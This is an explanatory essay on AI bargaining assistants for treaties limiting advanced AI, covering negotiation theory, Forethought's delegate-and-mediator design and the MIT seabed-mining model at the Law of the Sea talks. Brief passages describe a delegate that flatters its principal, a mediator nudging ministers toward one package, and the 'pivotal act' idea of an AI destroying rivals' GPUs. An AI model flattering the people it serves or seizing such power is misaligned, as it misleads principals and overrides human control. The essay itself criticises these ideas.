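# AI bargaining assistance in negotiating international limits on advanced AI

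## Why can two states miss a deal that both would accept?

An AI bargaining assistant is an AI system that helps the parties to a negotiation find, compare and draft agreements. It has no power to decide for them or to enforce what they sign. One proposed use is in talks between governments on limits to advanced AI, where it would model what each state wants, search for terms that all of them could accept, and draft those terms so that each state could check whether the others comply. Psychologists have found that negotiators often fail to reach a deal that would have made both sides better off. Political scientists have asked why states fight wars or pay for arms races when a settlement would leave everyone better off, and their answers have little to do with anybody overlooking good terms. How much an assistant could do depends on which of these problems is preventing a treaty on AI.

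"Limits on advanced AI" could take several forms. Governments could cap training compute, the total computation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). No developer in any member state could then train a model above the cap. They could agree to pause the training of new frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. They could license large data centres, requiring a permit with conditions to run one above a certain size. More modestly, they could share rules on which failures count as serious incidents, who must tell whom, and how quickly. A treaty might combine all of these, and each requires further choices, such as how high to set the cap and who does the inspecting. Having many items to negotiate helps the negotiators, because two governments will rarely care about every item equally.

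### Walk-away values and the zone of possible agreement

In negotiation theory, a party's walk-away value is what it expects to get if the talks fail, and it rejects any deal worth less than that. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party values above its walk-away value. This zone may be empty, but if it contains a deal and the parties still fail to reach one, the result is a missed agreement. A deal is efficient if no change to it would make one party better off without making another worse off. An efficient deal can still be unacceptable, since a treaty that gave one state everything it wanted would be efficient, but the other state would refuse to sign it.

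Suppose two states, X and Y, are negotiating over three issues: the level of a compute cap, the rules for inspection, and exports of AI chips. Each state divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it cares about each one. The numbers are invented.

| Issue | Points for X | Points for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the compute cap | 60 | 20 |
| Inspection rules | 30 | 20 |
| Chip exports | 10 | 60 |

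A state that gets its way on an issue gets all its points for that issue, and one that gets halfway gets half. If the two states meet in the middle on everything, each gets 50 points. Both do better if X gets its way on the cap and the inspection rules while Y gets its way on chip exports, because X cares mostly about the cap and Y mostly about chips. X then has 90 points and Y has 60.

Now suppose each state has a walk-away value of 55. Both would reject the even split, which gives each of them only 50, but both would accept the trade. Two delegations that had only tried to meet in the middle would wrongly conclude that no deal was possible.

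Y could instead propose a trade in which X gets its way only on the cap and Y gets its way on the rest. That trade is worth 60 to X and 80 to Y. Both trades are efficient and exceed both states' walk-away values, but X prefers the first and Y prefers its own proposal, so even after finding both, the states still have to settle which one to sign.

If the walk-away values rise to 65 for X and 85 for Y, the zone is empty, and even a perfect search would find no division of the three issues that both states would accept. The division that leaves Y the most while giving X its 65 concedes to X the whole cap, worth 60 to X, and a sixth of the inspection rules, worth another 5. Y keeps the chips and the rest of the inspection rules, which are together worth about 77 to Y, less than the 85 it needs.

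A missed deal and the absence of any deal both sides would accept look much the same from outside, because in either case talks collapse and each side blames the other. Analysts have to make a deliberate effort to distinguish them. Sebenius and Singh did so for the nuclear talks with Iran, asking whether any mutually acceptable deal existed before asking how best to reach one.

Two complications matter for AI. First, adding an issue can open a zone that was empty. If X and Y found a fourth issue worth 15 points to Y that X could concede without losing any points, Y's best outcome would rise to about 92 and a deal would become possible. Second, walk-away values can change. Each depends on a party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, objects to the habit of treating the BATNA as an outside option that does not depend on the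 other party. A sole supplier and its only customer will still be dealing with each other after talks break down, and what each gets then depends on what the other does. The same is true of two states that are both building advanced AI. Without a treaty, X's prospects depend on how fast Y builds, so a state can widen or close the zone by what it does outside the talks. It can also keep refusing a deal while time improves its position.

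### How often people overlook a deal

In laboratory exercises, negotiators often miss deals that both sides would accept. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin 2013), a report for the American Political Science Association, describes an exercise about the sale of a service station. The owner will not take less than $500,000 and the buyer will not pay more than $400,000, so no price alone suits both. The case notes mention in passing that the owner will want a job when he returns from a long trip. The buyer needs somebody to manage the station and can offer $395,000 and the job. Only 39% of the student pairs found that deal. When the experimenters told the buyers to think about what the seller wanted and why, 76% found it. When they told the buyers to imagine the seller's feelings, 54% did, an increase that was not statistically significant.

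Sometimes the parties want the same thing, so no trade is needed, but they fail to notice. Thompson and Hrebec call this the lose-lose effect in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*. Mansbridge and Martin report that across the 32 experiments Thompson and Hrebec pooled, negotiators failed to recognise compatible interests 46% of the time and settled for terms that were worse for both in about 20% of cases. Outside the laboratory, one city's police union was fighting to remove the police commissioner, unaware that the mayor who had appointed him privately wanted him gone too.

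The usual explanation is that people assume that what is good for the other side must be bad for their own, so they neither share information nor ask for it. In one experiment that Mansbridge and Martin cite, about 20% of negotiators offered any information about their own situation and 7% asked about the other side's. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that negotiators who learned about the other party's interests at the start earned more than those who learned late.

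This is the best evidence for a bargaining assistant, because software might be good at asking about priorities and trying out combinations of terms. But the evidence applies only partly to treaty talks. The experimenters wrote the good deal into the exercise, so they knew it existed. Diplomats can't be sure that such a deal exists, and some could not say what their own government would accept. A veteran negotiator at the World Trade Organization told the political scientist John Odell, who co-wrote the chapter on international talks, that "Most negotiators don't know their own bottom lines." Also, most of the early subjects were North American, and East Asian subjects tend to show different biases, so the percentages may not apply to talks that include China.

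### Why states fail to sign a deal that they can see

Professional delegations may overlook fewer deals than students do and still fail to reach one. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of how that happens. His puzzle is that war destroys things that both sides value, so there ought to be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the disputed sum, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, a range that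 exists because war is costly.

The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling with defeat, and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, because states can add side payments or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposedly indivisible issues are commitment problems, which come up below.

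*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) applies the puzzle to arms races. Weapons are expensive, and two states could in principle agree on the outcome that their arming would produce and save the money. For AI, however, the zone of possible agreement could be empty even though the race is expensive, because a data centre also brings income and research, and a state that gives it up loses those along with the military use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for technologies with both civilian and military applications, in which states want to curb the competition in arms without limiting the valuable civilian uses.

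If the zone exists, Fearon finds two reasons why rational governments might still fail to settle inside it. One is private information, meaning what a party knows about its own aims, strength or limits and may gain by hiding or misstating. States can't solve this by asking each other. If a state can get a better offer by claiming to be tougher than it is, it will make that claim whether or not it is true, so the other state learns nothing from hearing it. When Russia told Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

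The numbers for X and Y show how this can prevent a deal. Both have true walk-away values of 55. If Y claims that its value is 75 and X believes it, the most X can hope for falls from about 91 points to about 68, so Y has a good reason to exaggerate, and X can reason the same way. If both claim 75, the zone seems to vanish, because giving X 75 leaves at most 70 for Y. An assistant that accepted both claims would report that no deal exists.

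Some secrets are also dangerous to share. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well its army would fight, and Russia refused to make real concessions partly because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan could not correct this mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made winning harder.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one side expects the other to break it later. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the prize is worth 10 in total. State A is rising, and its chance of winning a war is 0.3 today but 0.7 from next year on. War costs B 2. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If B waits, A will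 be strong enough next year to push B's share down to 0.1 a year, because B could do no better by fighting then. Even if A hands over the entire prize this year to keep the peace, waiting is worth only 1.9 to B, so B attacks. In general, B attacks whenever *δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)<sup>2</sup>, where *δ* is the discount factor (0.9 here), *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning now and later, and *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war.

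A deal that permanently gave B a yearly share of 0.6 would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, and both states can see that they would prefer this to war today. But once A is strong, it will have an incentive to demand more, and no court or police force can make it keep its promise.

A race to build advanced AI could produce shifts in power of this sort. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular add a significant risk of pre-emptive war. But in Fearon's model, a rising state may also have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength in order to avoid an attack. A cap on training compute could be such a limit, provided the other side can tell whether the rising state is keeping it.

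That proviso involves verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that covert cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. States hold back because inspectors would see other things too. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage, and for some weapons no level of access does both. Where this transparency-security trade-off is severe, no deal is viable, even if the states have agreed on how to divide everything else. For AI, the worry would be that an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is training can also learn how the training is done or where the facility is vulnerable.

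Finally, governments need approval at home. The American separation of powers lets several bodies block a measure, and Mansbridge and Martin note that legislators may gain more from blocking a deal than from making one. Domestic opinion can also rule out good compromises before anyone proposes them. Coe and Vaynman attribute much of this to the trade-off over inspections, in which each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. But Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to the New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

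A bargaining assistant mainly searches for terms both states would accept. It could find the trade that X and Y missed, and perhaps the fourth issue that makes a deal possible where there was none. Neither discovery helps if Y is lying about its walk-away value, if X will be strong enough next year to abandon the treaty, if neither state can admit the other's inspectors, or if a legislature will vote the treaty down.

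## What would an AI bargaining assistant do, and who has proposed one?

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives the most detailed design for such an assistant. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. In this design, each party has an AI delegate that represents its interests, and a neutral AI mediator hears every party in confidence and proposes terms to all of them. The delegates talk to each other through the mediator. They contact their principals, the humans they represent, when there is a proposal to consider or a question that a human should settle.

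Forethought had all sorts of negotiations in mind, including commercial ones, so a version for treaties has to fill in some details. The example from the previous section can illustrate them. Its two invented states, X and Y, were negotiating over a compute cap, inspection rules and AI chip exports. X gave these issues 60, 30 and 10 points, and Y gave them 20, 20 and 60.

### From priorities to a draft treaty

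A delegate first reads its principal's background documents and builds a rough model of what the principal cares about. It then asks about whatever the documents leave most uncertain. Y's officials would probably struggle to produce the numbers 20, 20 and 60 if asked for them directly, so the delegate could instead ask how much of the chip issue they would concede to get their way completely on the cap. If they answer "about a third", the cap matters to Y about a third as much as chips do. A few more questions like this would settle the other weights.

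Y's walk-away value is harder to elicit because it depends on a forecast of what the world would look like without a treaty. Many negotiators don't know theirs, as the trade diplomat quoted earlier admitted. Y's trade and defence ministries might also answer the chip question differently, and somebody would have to tell the delegate whose answer counts. In Forethought's proposal, the delegate consults its principal during the talks when an issue is important and it can't confidently predict the principal's view. A delegate that asks too often will overwhelm ministers with questions, and one that asks too rarely may offer concessions that no minister would have approved.

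Each delegate also needs a model of the other side to choose a strategy. X's delegate could infer from Y's speeches, budgets and past votes that Y cares a lot about chips. The mediator has better information because Y's own delegate tells it this in confidence, and the design requires the mediator to use the information without passing it on to X. Y may still gain by misleading the mediator. Forethought accepts that no design can rule this out entirely and aims for one in which lying is rarely worthwhile.

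With a model of each party, the mediator can generate packages of terms and test them. Suppose each of the three issues can go X's way, Y's way or halfway. That makes 27 possible packages. If both walk-away values are 55, as before, only four packages beat them:

| Compute cap | Inspection rules | Chip exports | Points for X | Points for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's way | X's way | Y's way | 90 | 60 |
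| X's way | Halfway | Y's way | 75 | 70 |
| X's way | Y's way | Y's way | 60 | 80 |
| Halfway | X's way | Y's way | 60 | 70 |

The mediator can discard the package in the bottom row, because moving to the 75–70 package would help X without making Y worse off. The 90–60 and 60–80 packages are the trades that X and Y respectively pushed for in the previous section, and the 75–70 package is a compromise between them.

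Two people could work through a small negotiation by hand, but a real treaty might have ten issues with five possible settings each, which makes nearly ten million packages. In *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, Forethought says automated negotiation is most promising where there are too many possible compromises to search by hand, as in multi-issue diplomacy. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that a system could examine what different coalitions would think of each agreement. That would be useful for a treaty that could take effect without every state, because ten states can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

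The results of a search this large depend on how accurate the scores are. Adding up points assumes that the value of each issue doesn't depend on how the others are settled, which is often false in arms control. X may want a low compute cap only if inspectors can confirm that Y is keeping to it, so no fixed number of points for the cap would be correct. The delegate would then have to ask its principal to compare whole packages, which takes longer and gives less precise answers.

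The mediator must also decide which of the surviving packages to propose. Forethought would train it to help all parties reach "fair and desired outcomes", but people disagree about what is fair. If the mediator maximised total points, it would propose the 90–60 package. The mathematician John Nash proposed instead multiplying the parties' gains over their walk-away values and choosing the package with the largest product. The products are 175 for the 90–60 package, 300 for 75–70 and 125 for 60–80, so the mediator would propose the 75–70 compromise under Nash's rule. Both rules are defensible, but X would do much better under the one that maximises the total. *Epistemics and coordination*, a sympathetic 2026 critique of this family of tools posted on the forum LessWrong, warns that the structure of a bargaining process is never neutral. X and Y would have to negotiate which rule to use before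 the mediator could apply it. That negotiation might be easier than the main one if they held it before either could tell which rule would favour it.

A chosen package still has to be turned into a treaty. For example, "X gets its way on the cap" has to become a number of floating-point operations, a definition of a training run and a starting date. The mediator could do this with a single negotiating text, meaning one draft that all the parties criticise and the mediator revises until they accept or reject it. Forethought sketches two other tools that would help at this stage. One extracts the key terms of an agreement, checks its reading with the parties and suggests changes to unclear clauses before a dispute arises. The other, which it calls "charter tech", models the incentives that a set of rules would create, looks for ways to abuse them and proposes safer wording. Applied to a compute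 cap, it might identify that a developer could split one large training run into several that each stay below the limit.

Finally, each delegate takes the draft back to its principal and explains the trade-offs and why it would be difficult to get more. The humans then sign the draft, refuse it or send it back. Forethought also imagines systems that enforce some treaty provisions themselves. A bargaining assistant, as defined here, has no such power. But a minister who receives one polished package and a persuasive explanation of why nothing better is available may not feel very free to refuse. Showing the minister the other packages that passed the test, with their scores, would leave more of the decision to humans.

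### Which parts could work now

The *Sketches* cover six technologies, roughly in order of how achievable they are with present AI. Automated negotiation is second, after software that interviews the members of a group and looks for a decision they can all accept. Confidential monitoring, in which an AI auditor examines one party's secrets and reports only its conclusions, is last.

Forethought thinks that people can already experiment with automated negotiation and that it may soon improve on human negotiation. It suggests modest pilots, such as settling the temperature of an office or the topics for a meeting. It also says that the security a high-stakes negotiation needs is not possible today, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably pursue its principal's deeper interests instead of just pleasing the principal in the short term.

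Both problems would be severe in treaty talks. If the mediator leaked a state's walk-away value, a rival would learn how hard it could push. For high-stakes talks, Forethought suggests replacing the trusted third party who would ordinarily run the mediator with a cryptographically secure system whose code the parties can read. A delegate that flatters its principal could tell a president that an extreme opening demand is reasonable. It would then cause the kind of missed agreement it was designed to prevent.

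The security problem mostly concerns the shared mediator. A government could run a delegate on its own secure computers without anyone's permission, using it to work out its priorities and search for packages based on its best guess of what the other side wants. But it would lose the main advantage of the full design, which is that the mediator knows both sides' priorities. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses will.

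### Earlier versions of the idea

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a "Paretotopia", a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. He argued that AI could make such a future achievable by vastly increasing what there is to share, and that this prospect should weaken the motive to fight over shares.

Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources, and each values every doubling of its holdings equally. If total resources grow by 50%, a party that takes 90% of the new total gains about two and a half times as much value as it would from taking half, and the other party ends up poorer than it began. If resources grow a thousandfold, taking 90% gains only about 9% more value than taking half, and the other party still has 200 times what it started with. With thousandfold growth, it is therefore not worth trying to take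 90% instead of half if the chance of failing and ending up no better off than today is more than about 8%. With 50% growth, that chance would have to exceed 59%.

Drexler's 2024 article of the same title acknowledges that the argument has limits, since people value power over others as well as resources, and a single decision about an enormous expansion differs from a series of small ones. Governments negotiating over AI may well face a series of small decisions, because new models arrive every few months and each could look like a small advantage worth having. The article also claims that unequal resources need not threaten anyone's security, but leaves the case for this to further work. Rivals who fear each other's weapons will find that claim the hardest part of the argument to accept.

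Drexler hoped to enlarge the zone of possible agreement by changing what governments expect from the future, while a bargaining assistant would look for deals within the existing zone. He also suggested that people prepare draft agreements through track two diplomacy, or unofficial talks outside government channels. He expected that a "hard shove from reality" would one day discredit business as usual, and he wanted worked-out policies to be ready when it did. An assistant could help by producing and comparing these drafts long before any official talks began.

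In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues made cooperation a research topic for the field of AI as a whole. The topic includes machines that cooperate with each other and with people, and tools that help people cooperate. A treaty assistant would be one of many applications.

Lukas Finnveden's contribution to *Project Ideas* (2024), a series that Forethought hosts, is closer to the present proposal. Finnveden suggested that AI, being cheaper and faster than human negotiators, could handle talks with more parties and more options, and that humans would still read and approve the result. More speculatively, he suggested that AI systems could propose compromises that diplomats hesitate to propose themselves, because doing so reveals that they might accept them. A government could dismiss its AI system's proposal as a software error, so delegates could consider many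 more deals without weakening anyone's position.

This would work only while everybody believed that delegates make such errors. A delegate that represents its principal faithfully, as Forethought's design requires, gives the other side good reason to take its suggestions seriously. Routing ideas through the mediator seems better, because the other side would not know who suggested them. Finnveden was "honestly unsure" what the bottlenecks in negotiation are and how far AI could relieve them.

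A year later, Forethought was more confident. *AI Tools for Existential Security* proposed automated negotiation to help laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing, and recommended that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk focus on speeding up helpful AI applications of any kind. Forethought's more recent *Concrete projects* list, which is in rough order of enthusiasm, puts coordination tools sixth out of eight, and they are not among the projects Forethought says it is working on.

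Some funders are interested too. Under *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation invites proposals for tools that improve negotiation, bargaining and conflict resolution. It has awarded $213,707 to a Harvard University project (2024–2027), led by Finale Doshi-Velez, on AI for humanitarian crisis negotiation. The Foresight Institute seeks work on cooperation without a central authority through its *Coordination and accountability* call. None of these small research programmes is specifically about a treaty on AI.

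At least one plan for such a treaty also includes the idea. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Epistemics and coordination*, the scenario includes AI tools for reasoning and coordination as one possible reason the plan succeeds.

### Why build a limited system

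Some writers on AI risk expected the first group that built very capable AI to act alone, using its system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. They called this a pivotal act. The standard example, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. These writers thought a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, and that governments would be too slow or too divided to prevent it by agreement.

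In two posts in 2022, Andrew Critch objected to the idea of a laboratory shutting down its competitors by force. He argued that such a plan gives those competitors, and every government, a reason to regard the laboratory as a threat, and so could bring on the race and conflict it was supposed to end. Critch preferred what he called a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring about the change through many separate actions. He accepted that coordination is harder with more actors, but thought this path would require less extreme risks.

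A bargaining assistant is meant to make coordination easier. It also requires much less of the AI than a pivotal act, for which the system has to overpower every rival developer and its owners have to trust it with the means to do so. An assistant only searches, compares and drafts, and stops when the task is done. Drexler similarly described AI in general as services that perform tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources".

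In another essay in *Project Ideas*, Finnveden made a related proposal for a norm against any company or nation starting an intelligence explosion (a very rapid advance in which AI systems improve AI) on its own. A nation could go ahead only if someone else had already started one or if a majority of other nations agreed. Getting that majority would mean negotiating with close to a hundred governments, each with its own conditions, and software for searching large sets of packages might help. The exception for when someone else has already started is more worrying, because a state that merely suspected its rival of starting would have an excuse to start too, and better terms would not remove the suspicion. Finnveden notes that the norm would need credible ways for nations to verify that they were all slowing down.

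An assistant can't fully replace a pivotal act, because a pivotal act doesn't need the consent of the people it stops. *Epistemics and coordination* points out that some people would rather see everyone destroyed than an enemy country win, and that others profit from risks that fall mostly on the rest of the world. The first group may have no zone of possible agreement with its enemy. The second might accept a deal, but only if compensated for what it gives up. Negotiators would have to include these people in a treaty or find a way to proceed without them.

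### Speeding the tools up

The second strategic argument for an assistant is that its supporters can start work without waiting for anyone else. Delaying a dangerous technology may require broad agreement, but Forethought argues that people can often speed up a helpful one unilaterally. They could collect records of good negotiations as training data, build benchmarks that measure how well a system negotiates, add software around existing models to improve their performance, or persuade AI companies to set aside computing power for the work. When AI is advancing quickly, developing a tool a few months sooner might make it available before the risk it is meant to manage appears.

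The obvious reply is that companies will build negotiation tools anyway, because businesses negotiate constantly and would pay for help. Forethought largely agrees. It finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades, and thinks the most profitable ones might be brought forward by only weeks or months. In the *Sketches* it calls the eventual development of coordination tools "close to inevitable". *Epistemics and coordination* also says that some version is clearly coming, but that a three-month lead could still be worth a lot. It expresses doubt that even the best start-ups in this area would do much for international coordination, which is designed to resist the latest technological fad.

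The value of extra effort therefore depends on which part of the design it goes into. Companies have good commercial reasons to build delegates and the software that searches for packages, but much less reason to build a mediator secure enough for two nuclear powers, because it would have very few customers. Outside money could make the most difference there, and Forethought singles out diplomacy as a niche that may need help because it will adopt these tools late.

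A philanthropist could pay for such a mediator without asking either government, but it would be of no use until both governments agreed to share confidential information with it. Washington and Beijing would first have to negotiate, without its help, over who runs it, what code it uses and which rule it follows in choosing between packages.

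## Did computer models help in the Law of the Sea and later treaty talks?

For almost fifty years, diplomats have used software much simpler than Forethought's mediator. The best-known example is a computer model of the costs of deep-sea mining. Delegates used it in the late 1970s at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which wrote the treaty that governs the oceans. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, wrote that it "helped to bring consensus". J. D. Nyhart was not a neutral judge, because he had led the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that built the model. The delegates did agree on what mining companies should pay, but the United States rejected the treaty in 1982, and in 1994 governments set aside most of the payment scheme.

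### What should a seabed miner pay?

Lumps of ore called manganese nodules lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, many outside any country's waters. They contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that these minerals should be the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries took up the idea because they feared a few rich countries with the technology to mine the nodules would take them all. The industrialised countries wanted open access for anyone able to mine them.

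In the mid-1970s the negotiators moved towards a compromise in which companies would mine under contract to a new International Seabed Authority, which would also have its own mining business. They still had to decide how much a company would owe the Authority. Mati Pal explained in *Financial Arrangements*, a talk he gave during the negotiations, that the Authority acted as the representative of mankind. The American government's audit office, GAO, reviewed the 1977 and 1978 sessions and concluded that the treaty stood little chance unless the payments avoided heavy burdens on miners.

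The Authority could charge a fixed fee, a royalty (a percentage of the value of the metal) or a share of profits. A company would owe a fixed fee even if its mine failed, and a royalty even in years when it lost money. Under a profit share, it would owe nothing in a bad year, but the Authority might wait a long time for income and would have to trust the company's accounts. Developing countries wanted money early and reliably, while the companies wanted to pay only after they had earned something.

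Nobody knew how profitable seabed mining would be, because nobody had done it commercially. *The U.N. Law of the Sea Conference* (1979), an article by a lawyer who had attended several sessions, blamed the deadlock on philosophical differences, economic uncertainties and a lack of trust. An economic model could directly address only the economic uncertainties.

### The MIT model

*Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) described the model for companies and government agencies. It had almost 200 inputs, ranging from the depth of the water to the price of coal at the processing plant. Entering a deeper site changed the figures for the pumping power, the best width of pipe and the size of the mining ship, and the cost of each. A more distant port changed the number of transport ships. The program then set out all the costs and revenues year by year and calculated taxes, profits and the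 return on investment.

In the baseline run, a company would lift three million tons of nodules a year from a depth of 18,000 feet. It would spend about $560 million before selling any metal, then about $100 million a year on operations, and would take in about $258 million a year. The project's internal rate of return, the discount rate at which it breaks even, was 18.14%, so an investor who could earn more than that elsewhere at the same risk would not invest.

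Nyhart's team ran more than 100 variations. A 25% fall in revenue cut the return by about nine percentage points, and a 25% rise in the cost of building everything cut the return to about 15%. A two-year delay before the main investment lowered the return only to 17%, but the same delay between the investment and the start of mining lowered it to 13%.

Delegates from developing countries had reasons to be suspicious of the MIT model. *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (Nyhart, 1978) was a report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, an American government agency, and American companies would be among those paying the fees. But the MIT team had developed more than three quarters of its cost estimates independently of the four big mining consortia. Doelling also notes that the consortia, banks, other technical schools and American agencies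 had reviewed earlier drafts. A delegate who doubted the assumed price of nickel could enter a different one. Delegates could also question the team directly at seminars that Quaker and Methodist groups hosted outside the official meetings.

The model also produced results inconvenient for both sides. The usual account comes from *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 book on negotiation. India, speaking for the developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per mine site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. In the retelling in LitCharts' study guide *Law of the Sea Conference*, both sides were able to compromise after reviewing the model.

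Doelling's figures allow a rough check of this story. If investors require a 16% annual return, the baseline mine has a net present value of about $36 million, which is what it earns beyond that return in today's money. A $60 million upfront fee, with no tax relief, would turn this into a shortfall of about $24 million. It would cut the return from 18% to about 15%, as much as a 25% overrun in building costs would. That could well have deterred investors from an untried industry. But a $10 million fee would lower the return only to about 17.5%, so the American position that any initial fee was unacceptable was also hard to defend.

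The figures also suggest how the two sides could use their disagreement to reach a deal. Suppose the company discounts future money at 16% and the Authority at 8%. A payment of $130 million in ten years is then worth $60 million now to the Authority but only $29 million to the company. Replacing an immediate payment of $60 million with the later one would leave the Authority as well off and save the company $31 million in present value, which the two could share. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, lists this kind of dovetailing among the uses of models in negotiation. He adds that a model lets adversaries be "convinced" to move without appearing to concede to an opponent. A delegate who had publicly insisted on $60 million could cite the new evidence to explain his change of position to his government.

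### The compromise

Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the group that dealt with payments. He recalls taking the issue from a meeting of about 140 delegations to a group of about 30 experts, and finally to four negotiators, one from the United States and three from Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan, who represented the developing countries. Reducing the number of negotiators may have helped produce the agreement as much as the model did, but Koh used both, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

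The scheme they produced became Article 13 of the convention's third annex. A company would pay $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year until it began producing metal. From then on, it could choose between two payment systems.

| System | Royalty on the metal | Share of profits from mining |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty only | 5% for ten years, then 12% | None |
| Mixed | 2% until the company had recovered its costs with interest, then 4% | 35% to 50%, then 40% to 70%, rising with the company's return |

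The royalty-only system suited the Soviet Union, whose state enterprises did not calculate profit as Western companies did. At the baseline mine's revenue, it would have brought the Authority about $13 million a year for ten years and $31 million a year after that. The mixed system would have charged less at first, about $5 million a year in royalties, but the Authority would have collected much more if the mine did well.

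The 70% profit share applied only to the profit that the convention attributed to the mining itself. In the MIT baseline, most of the money went into processing the ore on land, and mining equipment accounted for only about 19% of the capital investment. The convention attributed profit in proportion to such costs, with a minimum of 25% for a company that handled every stage. That minimum would have applied here, so the 70% rate would have taken at most 17.5% of the company's total profit.

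That level of detail would have been very hard to negotiate by exchanging demands. The model computed facts, while the delegates decided what a given sum was worth to them and which combination to propose. But the evidence that the model changed the outcome comes mostly from participants, including Nyhart, who built it, and Sebenius, who served with the American delegation. Their accounts agree and make sense, but there was no parallel conference without a model for comparison.

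Even the facts turned out to be unreliable. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) put the gross investment for a mine of the same output at almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars, well over twice the MIT figure. Inflation explains some of the gap, but far from all of it. If the later estimate was closer to the truth, the delegates had agreed on how to divide profits that might never exist. Their scheme at least allowed for this, since the profit share would fall with the company's return.

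### The United States walks away

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and ordered a review of the draft treaty. His administration objected to clauses that could compel American companies to sell their mining technology to the Authority's own business and to developing countries. It also disliked the limits on production and the voting rules, which it thought would give the United States too little influence. The developing countries refused to reopen the whole bargain. Koh records that when the conference voted in 1982, 130 states supported the convention, 17 abstained and four, including the United States, voted against it.

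*The computer as mediator* had already warned in its abstract that the kind of rationality models provide may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies actively clash. Running the MIT model again could show what a technology transfer clause would cost, but it could not persuade an administration that considered such clauses wrong in principle. Sebenius (1984), in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, later analysed the financial agreement and its rejection by the United States.

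The other industrialised countries were also unhappy with the seabed rules, and a new round of consultations, begun in 1990, led to an implementing agreement in 1994. Its preamble, as published by the legal database Qanoon, refers to "market-oriented approaches" and to the wish for universal participation. The agreement set aside nearly all of Article 13, including every rate in the table above, and replaced these provisions with general principles, such as keeping payments within the range that mines on land pay. The text published by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library keeps an annual fee, set by the Authority's Council, and still allows a choice between payment systems. The US Senate has never approved American membership.

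The convention took effect only in 1994, so no company ever paid under the scheme that Koh's group had negotiated. Still, the model removed one serious obstacle, and its use showed that delegates from rich and poor countries could work from the same numbers. A different issue ultimately kept the United States out of the convention.

The Authority has since returned to MIT for help. *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019), an article on the deep-sea mining website DSM Observer, describes an MIT report that compared four rival models. The models differed in their assumptions about the cost of refining the ore, how quickly a mine would reach full production and whether to count the manganese. The article concludes that these unknowns affect financial results far more than fine adjustments to the royalty rate. Nyhart's variations had suggested the same in 1978. A briefing note from the International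 Seabed Authority (2022) uses MIT's newer model to present three options for a payment system.

Deciding what to leave out of a model can be a political question. Manganese makes up about 27% of a nodule in the 1978 baseline, but the modelled company earned nothing from it. South Africa, the world's largest producer of manganese, complained that the newer model also valued only cobalt, nickel and copper, according to DSM Observer's *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* (2022). South Africa wanted the calculation to include the effect of seabed mining on its own mines. Germany objected that the model omitted environmental and other external costs, which companies would otherwise not pay.

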